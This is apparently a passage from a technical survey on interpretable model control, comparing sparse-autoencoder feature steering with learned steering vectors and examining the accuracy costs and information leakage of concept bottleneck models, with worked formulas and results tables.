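Turning up the strength is a poor remedy. If the behaviour depends only on movement along the original direction, matching the original push would take 1.67 units of the first feature, because $1.67 \times 0.6 = 1$. But $(1.67, 0)$ differs from $(0.6, -0.8)$ by about 1.33 units perpendicular to the original direction, and this unneeded movement may do damage.

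Now add a third feature to the dictionary, $(0.57, -0.82)$, which points mostly away from the second. One unit of it rebuilds the vector almost perfectly, so it should steer well, but its label could be quite misleading. Mayne and colleagues found a similar case, in which one feature was strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts and hardly active on the positive ones. This suggests that the vector pushes that feature down. But the SAE gave the feature a strength of zero and instead activated another that points mostly the opposite way (cosine similarity −0.82) and was rarely active on either set of prompts.

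Negative feature weights are legible too, since "less of this feature" is as readable as "more of that one". Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the positive and negative prompts separately and subtracting the results, which keeps the SAE's inputs normal and allows negative weights. Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind had already tried this in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, on a vector that makes GPT-2 XL talk about weddings. The rebuilt vector steered notably worse than the original at medium strengths and slightly better at low and high ones. Some of the loss may come from the SAE's reconstruction error, which this method introduces twice, once for each side of the subtraction.

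Conmy and Nanda also tried keeping only the features that a person would pick by reading the labels, but the resulting vector was much worse. It improved drastically when they also subtracted a few features that were active only on the negative prompt. These features seemed to relate to the word "constantly", which appeared in both prompts, and Conmy and Nanda couldn't explain why subtracting them helped so much. So even when every part of a vector has a plausible label, the labels may not explain why the vector works.

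For anger, however, the more legible intervention worked better on this measure. A single feature extracted from their anger vector, accounting for 16% of the total feature strength on the relevant token, produced more angry text than the vector itself for the same amount of damage.

### Methods that avoid the encoder

The SAE's encoder produces the faulty strengths, but an engineer can replace it and keep the dictionary. Lewis Smith describes doing this with gradient pursuit. The algorithm adds the feature that best matches the missing part of the vector, adjusts the weights, and repeats up to a set number of features. On ordinary activations, this preserved more of the model's performance than the encoder did with the same number of features. Smith checked a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in how interpretable they were.

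Gradient pursuit avoids the bias problem, but it didn't rescue the task vectors. Kharlapenko and colleagues limited it to 5 or 20 features and couldn't keep the effect high. They had more success when they stopped trying to copy the vector and tried to copy what it does. Their method, task vector cleaning, starts from the encoder's weights $\theta$, steers with the rebuilt vector, and adjusts the weights to minimise

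$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the steered model's error on the task, and the second penalises using many features. In tests on several models, the method kept the task vectors' effect while cutting the number of active features by 50–80%.

The resulting vector is still a sum of dictionary features, so a person can read it if the labels are good, and many were. One antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite word. Much of a task vector seems to do nothing for the task, so an exact copy would waste features on it. This is the most encouraging result for legible steering among the rebuilding methods, but the tasks were simple and training the weights required task examples.

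Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, work in the other direction. They choose a labelled feature as the target and then look for whatever vector makes the model write text that activates it. First they steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 different vectors, fed the resulting text back through the model, and recorded how much the average strength of each feature had changed. They then fitted a linear rule,

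$$\hat{y} = xM + b,$$

which predicts the changes $\hat{y}$ from the vector $x$. The column $M_j$ is the direction that most increases feature $j$, while $b$ contains changes that tend to occur whichever vector they use. The targeted vector, before rescaling to unit length, is

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}.$$

They tested it on nine targets, including weddings, London and anger. A judge model rated how well the text met the target and how coherent it was. They scaled each rating from 0 to 1 and multiplied the two to get a score. The table gives each method's average score at its best steering strength.

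| Model | SAE feature | Average-difference vector | Targeted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.338 |

On the smaller model, aiming at a feature worked nearly three times as well as adding the feature's direction. Its advantage over the average-difference vector is less certain, because on the 9B model that advantage comes entirely from three targets (London, praise and weddings). The average-difference vector does slightly better across the other six.

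The targeted vector has a labelled target but is not itself a labelled feature, and it may contain anything that helps to reach the target, much like the "honesty" vector discussed earlier. It is partly legible because the measurement step can list every feature that a vector raises or lowers in the model's writing. A person can check that list to learn more than whether the vector worked, but the list is only as readable as the feature labels. In one example from Chalnev and colleagues, the largest change was in a feature with no clear pattern, and it was more than three times the next largest.

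They also tried vectors meant to raise the target feature without changing any others, which would have been easier to describe. On the 2B model, these vectors scored 0.120 on average, a third of the simpler formula's average.

### Features that detect a concept and features that produce it

One feature in Chalnev and colleagues' experiments activates on the name of a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years, so the model seems to use the feature to predict what comes next. The label "months" fairly describes what activates the feature, but it misleads someone who wants the model to write about months.

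Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this confusion explains much of the poor reputation of feature steering. They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which affect what it writes. To tell the two kinds apart, they apply the logit lens to each feature's direction and keep the 20 tokens that the direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in that list.

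The output score measures whether the feature actually makes the model produce the listed tokens. Arad and colleagues give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", amplify the feature, and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}} .$$

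A feature scores about 0.8 if it raises the probability of one of its tokens from near zero to 0.8, making that token the most likely to come next.

Two of their examples show how much the two scores can differ. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In samples from every layer of two Gemma models, few features scored highly on both measures. Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third.

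Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench and discarded features with output scores below 0.1. This raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, an 86% increase, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, a 21% increase. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered scores with the ones AxBench published, which were well below those from their unfiltered rerun. The two sets of unfiltered scores may differ because Arad and colleagues drew different instructions or because the judge model is unstable.

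Filtering also makes the test easier, because discarding a feature removes its concept from the test. At layer 31 the remaining features scored 0.470, against 0.401 for ReFT-r1, AxBench's trained single direction, but the ReFT-r1 score covers all the concepts. In a separate test by Arad and colleagues, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features. The higher average doesn't help an engineer who needs one of the discarded concepts.

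Still, there is no sign here that effective features are harder to read. A feature with a high output score promotes words that anyone can look up in advance, so the filter favours features with predictable effects. The features it removes may have labels that accurately describe what activates them, but not how they change the output.

Jørgensen and Hansen's results partly conflict with this account. When they stopped using the output score to help choose features, steering got only modestly worse. The features they chose for detecting a forum tag mostly produced the tag's topic as well. This may be because matching a feature against thousands of tagged posts is a stricter test than naming it from a few strong examples. Tags also describe broad topics, and a feature for baseball may be more likely to both detect and produce its subject than a feature for the word "primary". The results suggest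 that a description based on what a feature detects can be good enough for steering if people test it properly.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tests the connection on a larger scale, with 90 SAEs covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. A language model described each feature from a set of examples, then predicted which new passages would activate it. The interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. The researchers used AxBench's ratings to measure steering on 100 described features per SAE.

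They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, take every possible pair of SAEs and check whether the more interpretable one also steers better. If the rankings agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

Suppose four SAEs, listed from least to most interpretable, have steering scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.30. The interpretability and steering rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1, complete reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

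For the 90 SAEs, tau was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This means the more interpretable SAE of a pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The researchers then selected features by how much they change the model's confidence. In the version they used, the measure is

$$\Delta C = \log\frac{p_{\text{normal}}}{p_{\text{amplified}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If amplifying a feature lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.1, then $\Delta C = \log 5 \approx 1.61$. They looked for features with large changes in either direction, tested several groups of them, and kept the best group for each SAE.

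| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The measure doesn't depend on what a feature means, and it more than doubled the scores. Among the selected features, tau fell to 0.082, with an interval from −0.056 to 0.224. (The October 2025 version of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* gave −0.069, but it compared interpretability with the *percentage gain* from selection. SAEs that steer badly at first have more room for a large percentage gain, so the two figures aren't interchangeable.)

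The comparison covers only SAEs, 90 in total, so a tau near zero between interpretability and steering performance does not show that legibility makes steering less effective. If anything, it slightly favours legibility, because an engineer could choose the most interpretable SAE without expecting worse steering.

The zero correlation is also limited evidence, because the interpretability score describes a whole SAE while the later steering score comes from a few selected features. Those features could be much easier or harder to interpret than the rest of their dictionary, and the correlation wouldn't show it. Keeping the best-performing group for each SAE may also add noise, which would make any real relationship look weaker. And the interpretability score only measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active, so it could miss the "months" problem completely. The study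 is a good reason not to choose an SAE for steering by its interpretability score, but it doesn't show that well-described features steer badly.

Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAEs with about 10 active features per token against denser ones and found that sparsity made little difference to steering. This makes it less likely that AxBench got poor results because its SAEs were fairly dense. Sparsity had seemed to matter because tau before selection was 0.543 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token and slightly negative among those with 520 or more, though each group had only 15 SAEs.

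These findings can both be true, since one is about predicting which SAEs steer well and the other is about how well individually chosen features steer. Other evidence counts against making SAEs as sparse as possible. Kharlapenko and colleagues got better results from task vector cleaning with denser SAEs, and Smith found that a dictionary trained with 99 active features gave better reconstructions even when limited to far fewer. The advantage of sparsity may be smaller side effects, since *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* reports less unwanted movement.

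### Which causes better tools could remove

Engineers can already work around the encoder's bias and its lack of negative strengths, which are limits of one procedure. They can also fix detection labels by using an output score, which takes only about one run of the model per feature and needs no examples of the concept.

Some concepts are split between several features. Conmy and Nanda's wedding prompt activated two features for the word "weddings" and another for its ending. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* finds that features pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe for the behaviour steer about as well as the top-ranked ones. An engineer can include these features to improve the fit, but the reader then has more labels to check.

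Missing features are harder to deal with. Chalnev and colleagues found no feature specific to London in their SAE for the 9B model, so they combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Steering with this mixture directly scored 0.112, while a vector learned with the mixture as its target scored 0.314. A larger SAE might well have a London feature, but some concepts will probably always be too rare to have their own.

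Even with a very good dictionary, labelled features may still steer less well than learned directions. A trained vector can point in any direction, and matching it closely might take more features than a person can keep track of. Task vector cleaning suggests that a short list of features is enough for finding antonyms or translating words, but nobody has shown the same for a behaviour as diffuse as corrigibility, where dozens of features differ between the two sets of prompts.

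A vector's meaning may also depend on which features are already active when the engineer adds it. Mayne and colleagues point out that pushing against an active feature weakens it, but if the feature is inactive, the same push may instead activate a feature that points the other way. They raise this as a possibility and didn't test its effect on behaviour. If it does change behaviour, some vectors have no single description that is correct for every prompt, and a label that passes its checks on one set of prompts could fail on another.

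## Concept bottlenecks and the accuracy lost to missing concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) must base its answers entirely on a fixed list of named concepts, so its answers get worse if the list leaves out something important. Steering is less restricted, because an engineer who finds no labelled feature for a behaviour can still use an unlabelled vector. CBMs are also easier to test like for like than steering methods, since researchers can train the same network on the same pictures with and without the list.

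### How a bottleneck works

A CBM has two parts. The encoder $g$ turns an input $x$, such as a photograph of a bird, into scores for a list of concepts. The label predictor $f$ turns those scores into an answer:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

The label predictor does not take the photograph as input. It is often a single linear layer, so a person can read off how much each concept counts towards each species.

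Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two parts on pictures with known concepts $c$ and known labels $y$. Independent training fits $g$ to the true concepts and fits $f$ to predict the label from the *true* concepts. Sequential training fits $g$ in the same way but then fits $f$ to the concepts that $g$ *predicts*, mistakes included. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

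$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_C\big(g(x),\, c\big),$$

where $L_Y$ measures errors in the answer and $L_C$ errors in the concepts. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. At zero the model is an ordinary network with no meaningful concepts, and as $\lambda$ grows the result approaches sequential training. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "hard" for a CBM with independent training whose label predictor receives only a yes or no for each concept.

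A person can intervene by correcting a concept. Suppose, with invented weights, that a CBM has to tell a crow from a brown thrasher:

- crow score = 2 × (black wings) + 1 × (thick beak)
- thrasher score = 2 × (brown wings) + 1 × (curved beak)

The encoder misreads the wings, giving 0.1 for black and 0.9 for brown. It gives 0.8 for a thick beak and 0.3 for a curved one. The crow scores 1.0 and the thrasher 2.1, so the model answers "thrasher". A user who can see that the wings are black sets black wings to 1 and brown wings to 0. When the label predictor runs again on the corrected list, the crow scores 2.8 and the thrasher 0.3, so the answer changes to "crow". Koh and colleagues likewise group the wing-colour concepts, so one correction updates all of them.

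### The original results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested CBMs on CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and on about 36,000 knee X-rays that radiologists had graded for arthritis. The bird models used 112 concepts and the knee models ten, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. Knee grades run from 0 to 3, and the table shows the root-mean-square error in the predicted grade, so lower is better.

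| Model | Knees: error in grade | Birds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |
| Ordinary network, also trained on the concept labels | 0.425 | 83.8% |

On the bird task, the independent CBM was 6.5 points less accurate than the ordinary network, and the joint CBM was 2.4 points less accurate. But the joint model's $\lambda$ was only 0.01, so the meaning of its concept scores could change fairly freely during training. On the knee task, every CBM did better than the ordinary network.

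Much of the knee advantage probably comes from the annotations rather than the bottleneck, because the CBMs learned from concept labels that the ordinary network never had. When Koh and colleagues gave an ordinary network the same labels as an extra training task, the best CBM's lead shrank to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. Against that stronger baseline, the joint CBM's accuracy loss on the birds grows to 3.7 points. Still, the bottleneck causes almost no accuracy loss on the knees, which is a good result for legibility. This is because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so the list contains most of what the model needs.

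A bottleneck can also help when training data are short. Koh and colleagues work out a simple linear case in which the label depends on the input only through the concepts. Excess error is the part of the error due to limited data. An independent CBM's excess error, as a fraction of an ordinary model's, is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts, $d$ the number of input dimensions, $\sigma_Y^2$ the noise in the label and $\sigma_C^2$ the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 input dimensions, label noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the fraction is at most $1 - 0.9/1.1$, or about 18%. On the knee X-ray task, the sequential CBM did about as well with a quarter of the data as the ordinary network with all of it.

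Correcting concepts reduced error on both tasks. Replacing two of the ten knee concepts with the radiologists' values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird task needed corrections to several groups of concepts before accuracy rose much, partly because Koh and colleagues picked the groups at random. They call the bird results optimistic, since the simulated user never makes a mistake. For the knees they also trained a joint model with $\lambda$ at 0.01, and correcting its concepts made its predictions slightly worse. The setting that improves accuracy can therefore remove the control that the bottleneck was meant to provide.

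The bottleneck clearly helped in one test with the birds. Koh and colleagues trained the models on images with each species pasted onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's accuracy was 37.3%, against 51.8% for the joint and independent CBMs. Koh and colleagues designed the test so that relying on backgrounds would lower accuracy, and they don't expect every list of concepts to prevent that reliance.

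### Bottlenecks without hand annotation

Annotating every training picture with every concept takes a lot of work. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start instead from an already trained network. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of pictures, find the direction in the network's activations that separates pictures with the concept from those without, and score new pictures along that direction. They can also get the direction from the concept's name alone, using CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in the same space.

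In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also automate the choice of concepts. They ask the language model GPT-3 for the important features of each class and delete any concept too close to a class name, since "lemon" would be a poor explanation of why a picture shows a lemon. They then train a layer so that each unit tracks CLIP's score for one concept.

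Each row below compares a CBM with an unrestricted classifier built on the same underlying network. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are collections of everyday pictures.

| Method | Data | Concepts | Unrestricted | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, annotated concepts | CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1% | 52.0% |
| Post-hoc, CLIP concepts | CIFAR-100 | 527 | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Label-free | CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
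| Label-free | CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Label-free | ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% |

The accuracy gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 18 points to 5 as the list of concepts grows. The methods differ in other ways, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues also suspect that their 170 concepts were too few for such fine distinctions. When they added an unlabelled term computed directly from the activations, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 68.0%, so the network contained information that the named concepts didn't capture.

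Oikarinen and colleagues' CBM uses only 25 to 35 concepts per class to keep its decisions readable, and this sparsity lowers accuracy by itself. As a control, they tested an equally sparse classifier without named concepts, which scored 74.4% on ImageNet. So about 1.8 of the 4.2 points the CBM lost there come from sparsity and 2.4 from the concepts. On CIFAR-100, the sparse control scored only 58.3%, well below the CBM.

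By 2026 the accuracy gap had nearly disappeared on some benchmarks. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) looks for concepts that the network already represents. The method runs a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings, has a multimodal language model name the directions and discard those that are hard to see or irrelevant, and keeps the set that best reconstructs the embeddings. The label predictor uses only the reconstructed embeddings. Over 11 tasks, the method averaged 86.97% accuracy, against 87.38% for an unrestricted linear classifier on the original embeddings. It slightly outperformed that classifier on ImageNet and CUB, and its largest loss was 1.8 points, on skin lesions.

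High accuracy doesn't prove that the concept names are right, however. If a list has as many independent directions as the embedding has dimensions, a linear layer can recover the whole embedding from the scores, even if the names are wrong. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this problem by replacing the concepts with random directions. Gong and colleagues choose concepts by how well they reconstruct the embedding, so their 0.4-point gap is better evidence that a bottleneck can keep the information than that the names describe the scores accurately.

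### The least a missing concept can cost

As *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains, the concepts form an information bottleneck that limits how well a CBM can predict. Information theory gives the exact size of the loss. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the right answer and $C$ the concepts. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the right answer. For a predictor $q$ that sees only $C$, its average is

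$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(Y\mid C)\right] = H(Y\mid C) + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid C)\,\Vert\, q(Y\mid C)\big)\right].$$

$H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the concepts are known. The second term is a penalty for using the wrong probabilities, and it is zero for the best predictor. So the best possible loss is $H(Y\mid C)$ from the concepts and, by the same argument, $H(Y\mid X)$ from the full input. If $C$ is computed from $X$, anyone who has $X$ learns nothing more from $C$, and $H(Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid X, C)$. The extra loss is therefore

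$$H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid X) = H(Y\mid C) - H(Y\mid X, C) = I(Y; X\mid C).$$

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much more the input reveals about the answer once the concepts are known. It is never negative. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines a set of concepts as complete if this quantity is close to zero.

A concept bottleneck model might classify photographs of four equally likely species: crow, raven, robin and wren. A photograph is enough to identify each one, so $H(Y\mid X) = 0$. The only concept is "black plumage", which separates the crow and raven from the robin and wren. For a black bird, the best label predictor gives the crow and the raven 50% each. Its log loss is $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit and it is right half the time, which more training can't improve. Adding "black tail" would not help, because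 it splits the species the same way. Adding "larger of the two" would separate both pairs and bring the loss to zero.

*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper bound on the error rate of the best guess. Leaving aside a term for differences between predicted and corrected concepts, the bound is $\tfrac{1}{2}H(Y\mid C)$, where $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the concepts are known. For the four birds, the bound is 50%, which equals the actual error rate.

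But a loss in bits doesn't always lower accuracy. Suppose a crow is 95% likely given one blurry photograph and 65% likely given another, and both photographs have the same concept values. A predictor that uses only the concepts assigns 80% to both. It still predicts "crow" each time, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its log loss is higher.

The floor applies even to the best possible predictor, and real predictors do worse. Better training can close some of that gap. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains the label predictor with an unrestricted network as its teacher and adds no unlabelled path. This can help the model use its concepts well, but it can't supply information that the concepts lack. A CBM gets below the floor only if its scores carry information beyond the concepts they name, which researchers call leakage.

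### Taking concepts away

Espinosa Zarlenga trained concept bottleneck models (CBMs) on CUB with different numbers of concepts. Using fewer concepts reduced accuracy most in the models that let through the least information beyond the concepts, such as independent CBMs. With 22 concepts, an independent CBM reached 47.6% accuracy, while a hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled numbers reached 73.3%.

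*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test that adds AwA2, a set of pictures of 50 kinds of animal. The last row of the table shows how well a linear classifier does when it receives only the annotated concepts.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 | Animals, 85 | Animals, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
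| Hard CBM | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Linear classifier on annotated concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

With the full concept lists, legibility reduces accuracy by almost nothing. With nine animal concepts, it reduces accuracy by 24.3 points. About two-thirds of that loss would remain even if the encoder never made a mistake, because a linear classifier with all nine annotations is only 76.2% accurate.

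The bird results are different, because perfect knowledge of the 22 concepts would give 84.9% accuracy, more than the ordinary network reaches, yet the CBM gets 47.9%. The missing concepts seem to lower accuracy indirectly here. When the CBM gets one of the full 112 concepts wrong, the others can make up for it because many of them overlap, and a set of 22 leaves fewer concepts to do this.

The choice of concepts matters as well as the number. Both bird experiments kept a random quarter of the concept groups. Chen and colleagues instead add concepts one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest value of

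$$I(c_i; y) - \text{average of } I(c_i; c_j) \text{ over the concepts } c_j \text{ already chosen}.$$

This favours concepts that are informative about the species and overlap little with those already on the list. For example, "red chest" adds almost nothing once "red breast" is included. They report that even a sequentially trained version keeps strong accuracy with few concepts, so the drop to 48% probably overstates the accuracy a designer limited to 22 concepts would lose.

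The 100% figure for the complete bird list depends on how the photographs were labelled. The original annotators described each photograph separately, but Koh and colleagues replaced those descriptions with a majority vote for each species. If most crows have black wings, every crow counts as having them, even in a photograph that hides the wings. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each species then has a unique pattern of concepts, so the pattern alone identifies the species. When they trained classifiers on the original descriptions, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds.

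So the same 112 concepts are complete under one labelling and far from complete under the other. The 37.5% isn't a strict limit, because a single crowdworker labelled each photograph and some of the labels are wrong. But an encoder trained on species-level labels can learn to recognise the species and fill in its usual concepts, and Saralajew and colleagues find signs that this happens. The near-zero gap on the complete bird list is therefore weak evidence that *visible* concepts cost nothing. (The floor derived above doesn't apply to the species-level labels either. Nobody computed them from the photograph, so they can contain information that it lacks.)

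### Why a concept is missing

Some missing concepts have ordinary names, but nobody has annotated them. Espinosa Zarlenga's example is a list of concepts for classifying animals that omits "scales", which a model needs to recognise reptiles. Adding such concepts takes time and money, though language models now reduce the expense by proposing lists. More elaborate architectures are a poor substitute for adding the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses pictures of artificial robots and deliberately leaves foot shape off the list. It tests three architectures that pass extra information to the label predictor and could in principle have recovered foot shape, but none made up for its absence. In one of them, the information about unfamiliar feet was present, but the model encoded it differently from the information about familiar feet and made little use of it.

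Other concepts have names and annotations but too few examples. Radiologists had recorded 18 features of the knees besides the grade, including cysts. Koh and colleagues dropped eight because each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays. The encoder couldn't learn them well, and keeping them made the predicted grades less accurate. More X-rays showing these features might solve the problem.

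A network may rely on a texture or a combination of shapes that has no name in any language, and a language model asked for a list of concepts can't propose it. People can invent a term for such a pattern if they can learn to recognise it from examples. Dermatologists presumably did so with "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma and one of the eight concepts that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for skin lesions. The permanent loss of accuracy comes from patterns that people can't recognise reliably even after seeing many examples, because even with a name, people couldn't check whether the pattern was present.

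Nobody has measured how much of the remaining gap comes from such patterns. The small losses Gong and colleagues found suggest that they account for little of it on everyday pictures, provided the names Gong and colleagues used are accurate. The problem may be worse for specialised tasks, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP less reliable for specialised medical concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that automatically generated concept lists are of little use where no general model understands the field.

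Sometimes the information missing from the concepts is also missing from the input. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. If the biopsy contains some trace of the spread, an unrestricted network could use it, and the bottleneck reduces accuracy. If the biopsy contains no trace, removing the bottleneck wouldn't help, and another scan is needed to get the information.

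## Hidden information that keeps concept bottlenecks accurate

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) with an incomplete list of concepts can still match the accuracy of an unrestricted network if its concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. A study of such a model will find almost no loss of accuracy from legibility, but only because the bottleneck failed to restrict the model to the named concepts.

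Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CBM has to identify the crow, raven, robin and wren from the previous section using one concept, "black wings". The true concept can't separate a crow from a raven. But the encoder could learn to give crows a score of 0.83 and ravens 0.80, and the label predictor could then compute

$$\text{crow score} - \text{raven score} = 200 \times (\text{black wings} - 0.815).$$

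The difference is 3 for a crow and −3 for a raven, which makes the model about 95% confident in the right answer for each bird. A person reading the scores would see two birds that probably have black wings, and a test of concept accuracy would mark both scores as correct. If a user then confirms that the raven's wings are black and sets its score to 1, the difference rises to 37, and the model becomes virtually certain that the raven is a crow.

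A real CBM trained on the CUB bird photographs did something similar. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that its label predictor separates two woodpecker species by the encoder's confidence in "solid breast pattern". Confidence is below 70% for red-bellied woodpeckers and higher for nearly all red-headed ones. This leak happens to make sense, because a red-headed woodpecker's breast is plain white and a red-bellied one's often has orange dots. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a leak that doesn't make sense, in which a model predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

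Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't stop the score from carrying other information. In one of their tests, a CBM had to name the shape of an object using concepts for its other properties, such as colour and size. These properties are little help in predicting shape, so a model with a working bottleneck should do little better than guessing among four options. The ordinary CBM was right 100% of the time, while two designs that turn the scores into yes or no before predicting the answer were right about 30% of the time.

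### Measuring leakage

Researchers distinguish two kinds of leakage, both defined by mutual information. $I(A;B)$ is the amount that $A$ reveals about $B$, and it is zero if they are unrelated. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's representation of it, and $Y$ the right answer. Task leakage occurs when the representation reveals more about the answer than the true concept does:

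$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

Inter-concept leakage occurs when it reveals more about another concept $C_j$ than the true concept does:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

For example, the "black wings" score might be slightly higher for birds with thick beaks, beyond any real link between wings and beaks.

Parisini and colleagues turn both inequalities into scores. Their concepts-task leakage score for one concept is

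$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y)}{H(Y)}\right),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example above, four equally likely species give 2 bits of uncertainty, and true wing colour removes 1 bit. If the robin and wren share a score, the leaky version removes 1.5 bits, so the leakage score is $(1.5 - 1)/2 = 0.25$. The inter-concept score makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts.

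They check these scores against an intervention score. To calculate it, they train a label predictor on the true concepts and measure its accuracy, then subtract the finished CBM's accuracy when every concept is replaced with its true value. A CBM that uses its concepts as named should score about zero. The table compares pairs of CBMs on three artificial datasets. The two models in each pair predict the answer and the concepts about equally well.

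| Data | Accuracy, low-leakage CBM | Accuracy, high-leakage CBM | Intervention score, low-leakage | Intervention score, high-leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 99.0% | 99.1% | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0.000 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.674 |

On 3dshapes, a label predictor trained on the true concepts is always right. A score of 0.674 therefore means that the leaky CBM's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33% once every concept was correct, a drop nobody could have predicted from its accuracy figures.

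However, a good intervention score doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues found severe leakage in some concept embedding models (CEMs) that respond well to corrections. CEMs represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. The researchers also cite a test on CUB in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left a CEM's accuracy essentially unchanged.

A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* reports almost no leakage for one architecture, but only because that architecture predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. And a score that looks at one concept at a time can miss information that several concepts carry only in combination. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, instead estimate

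$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C),$$

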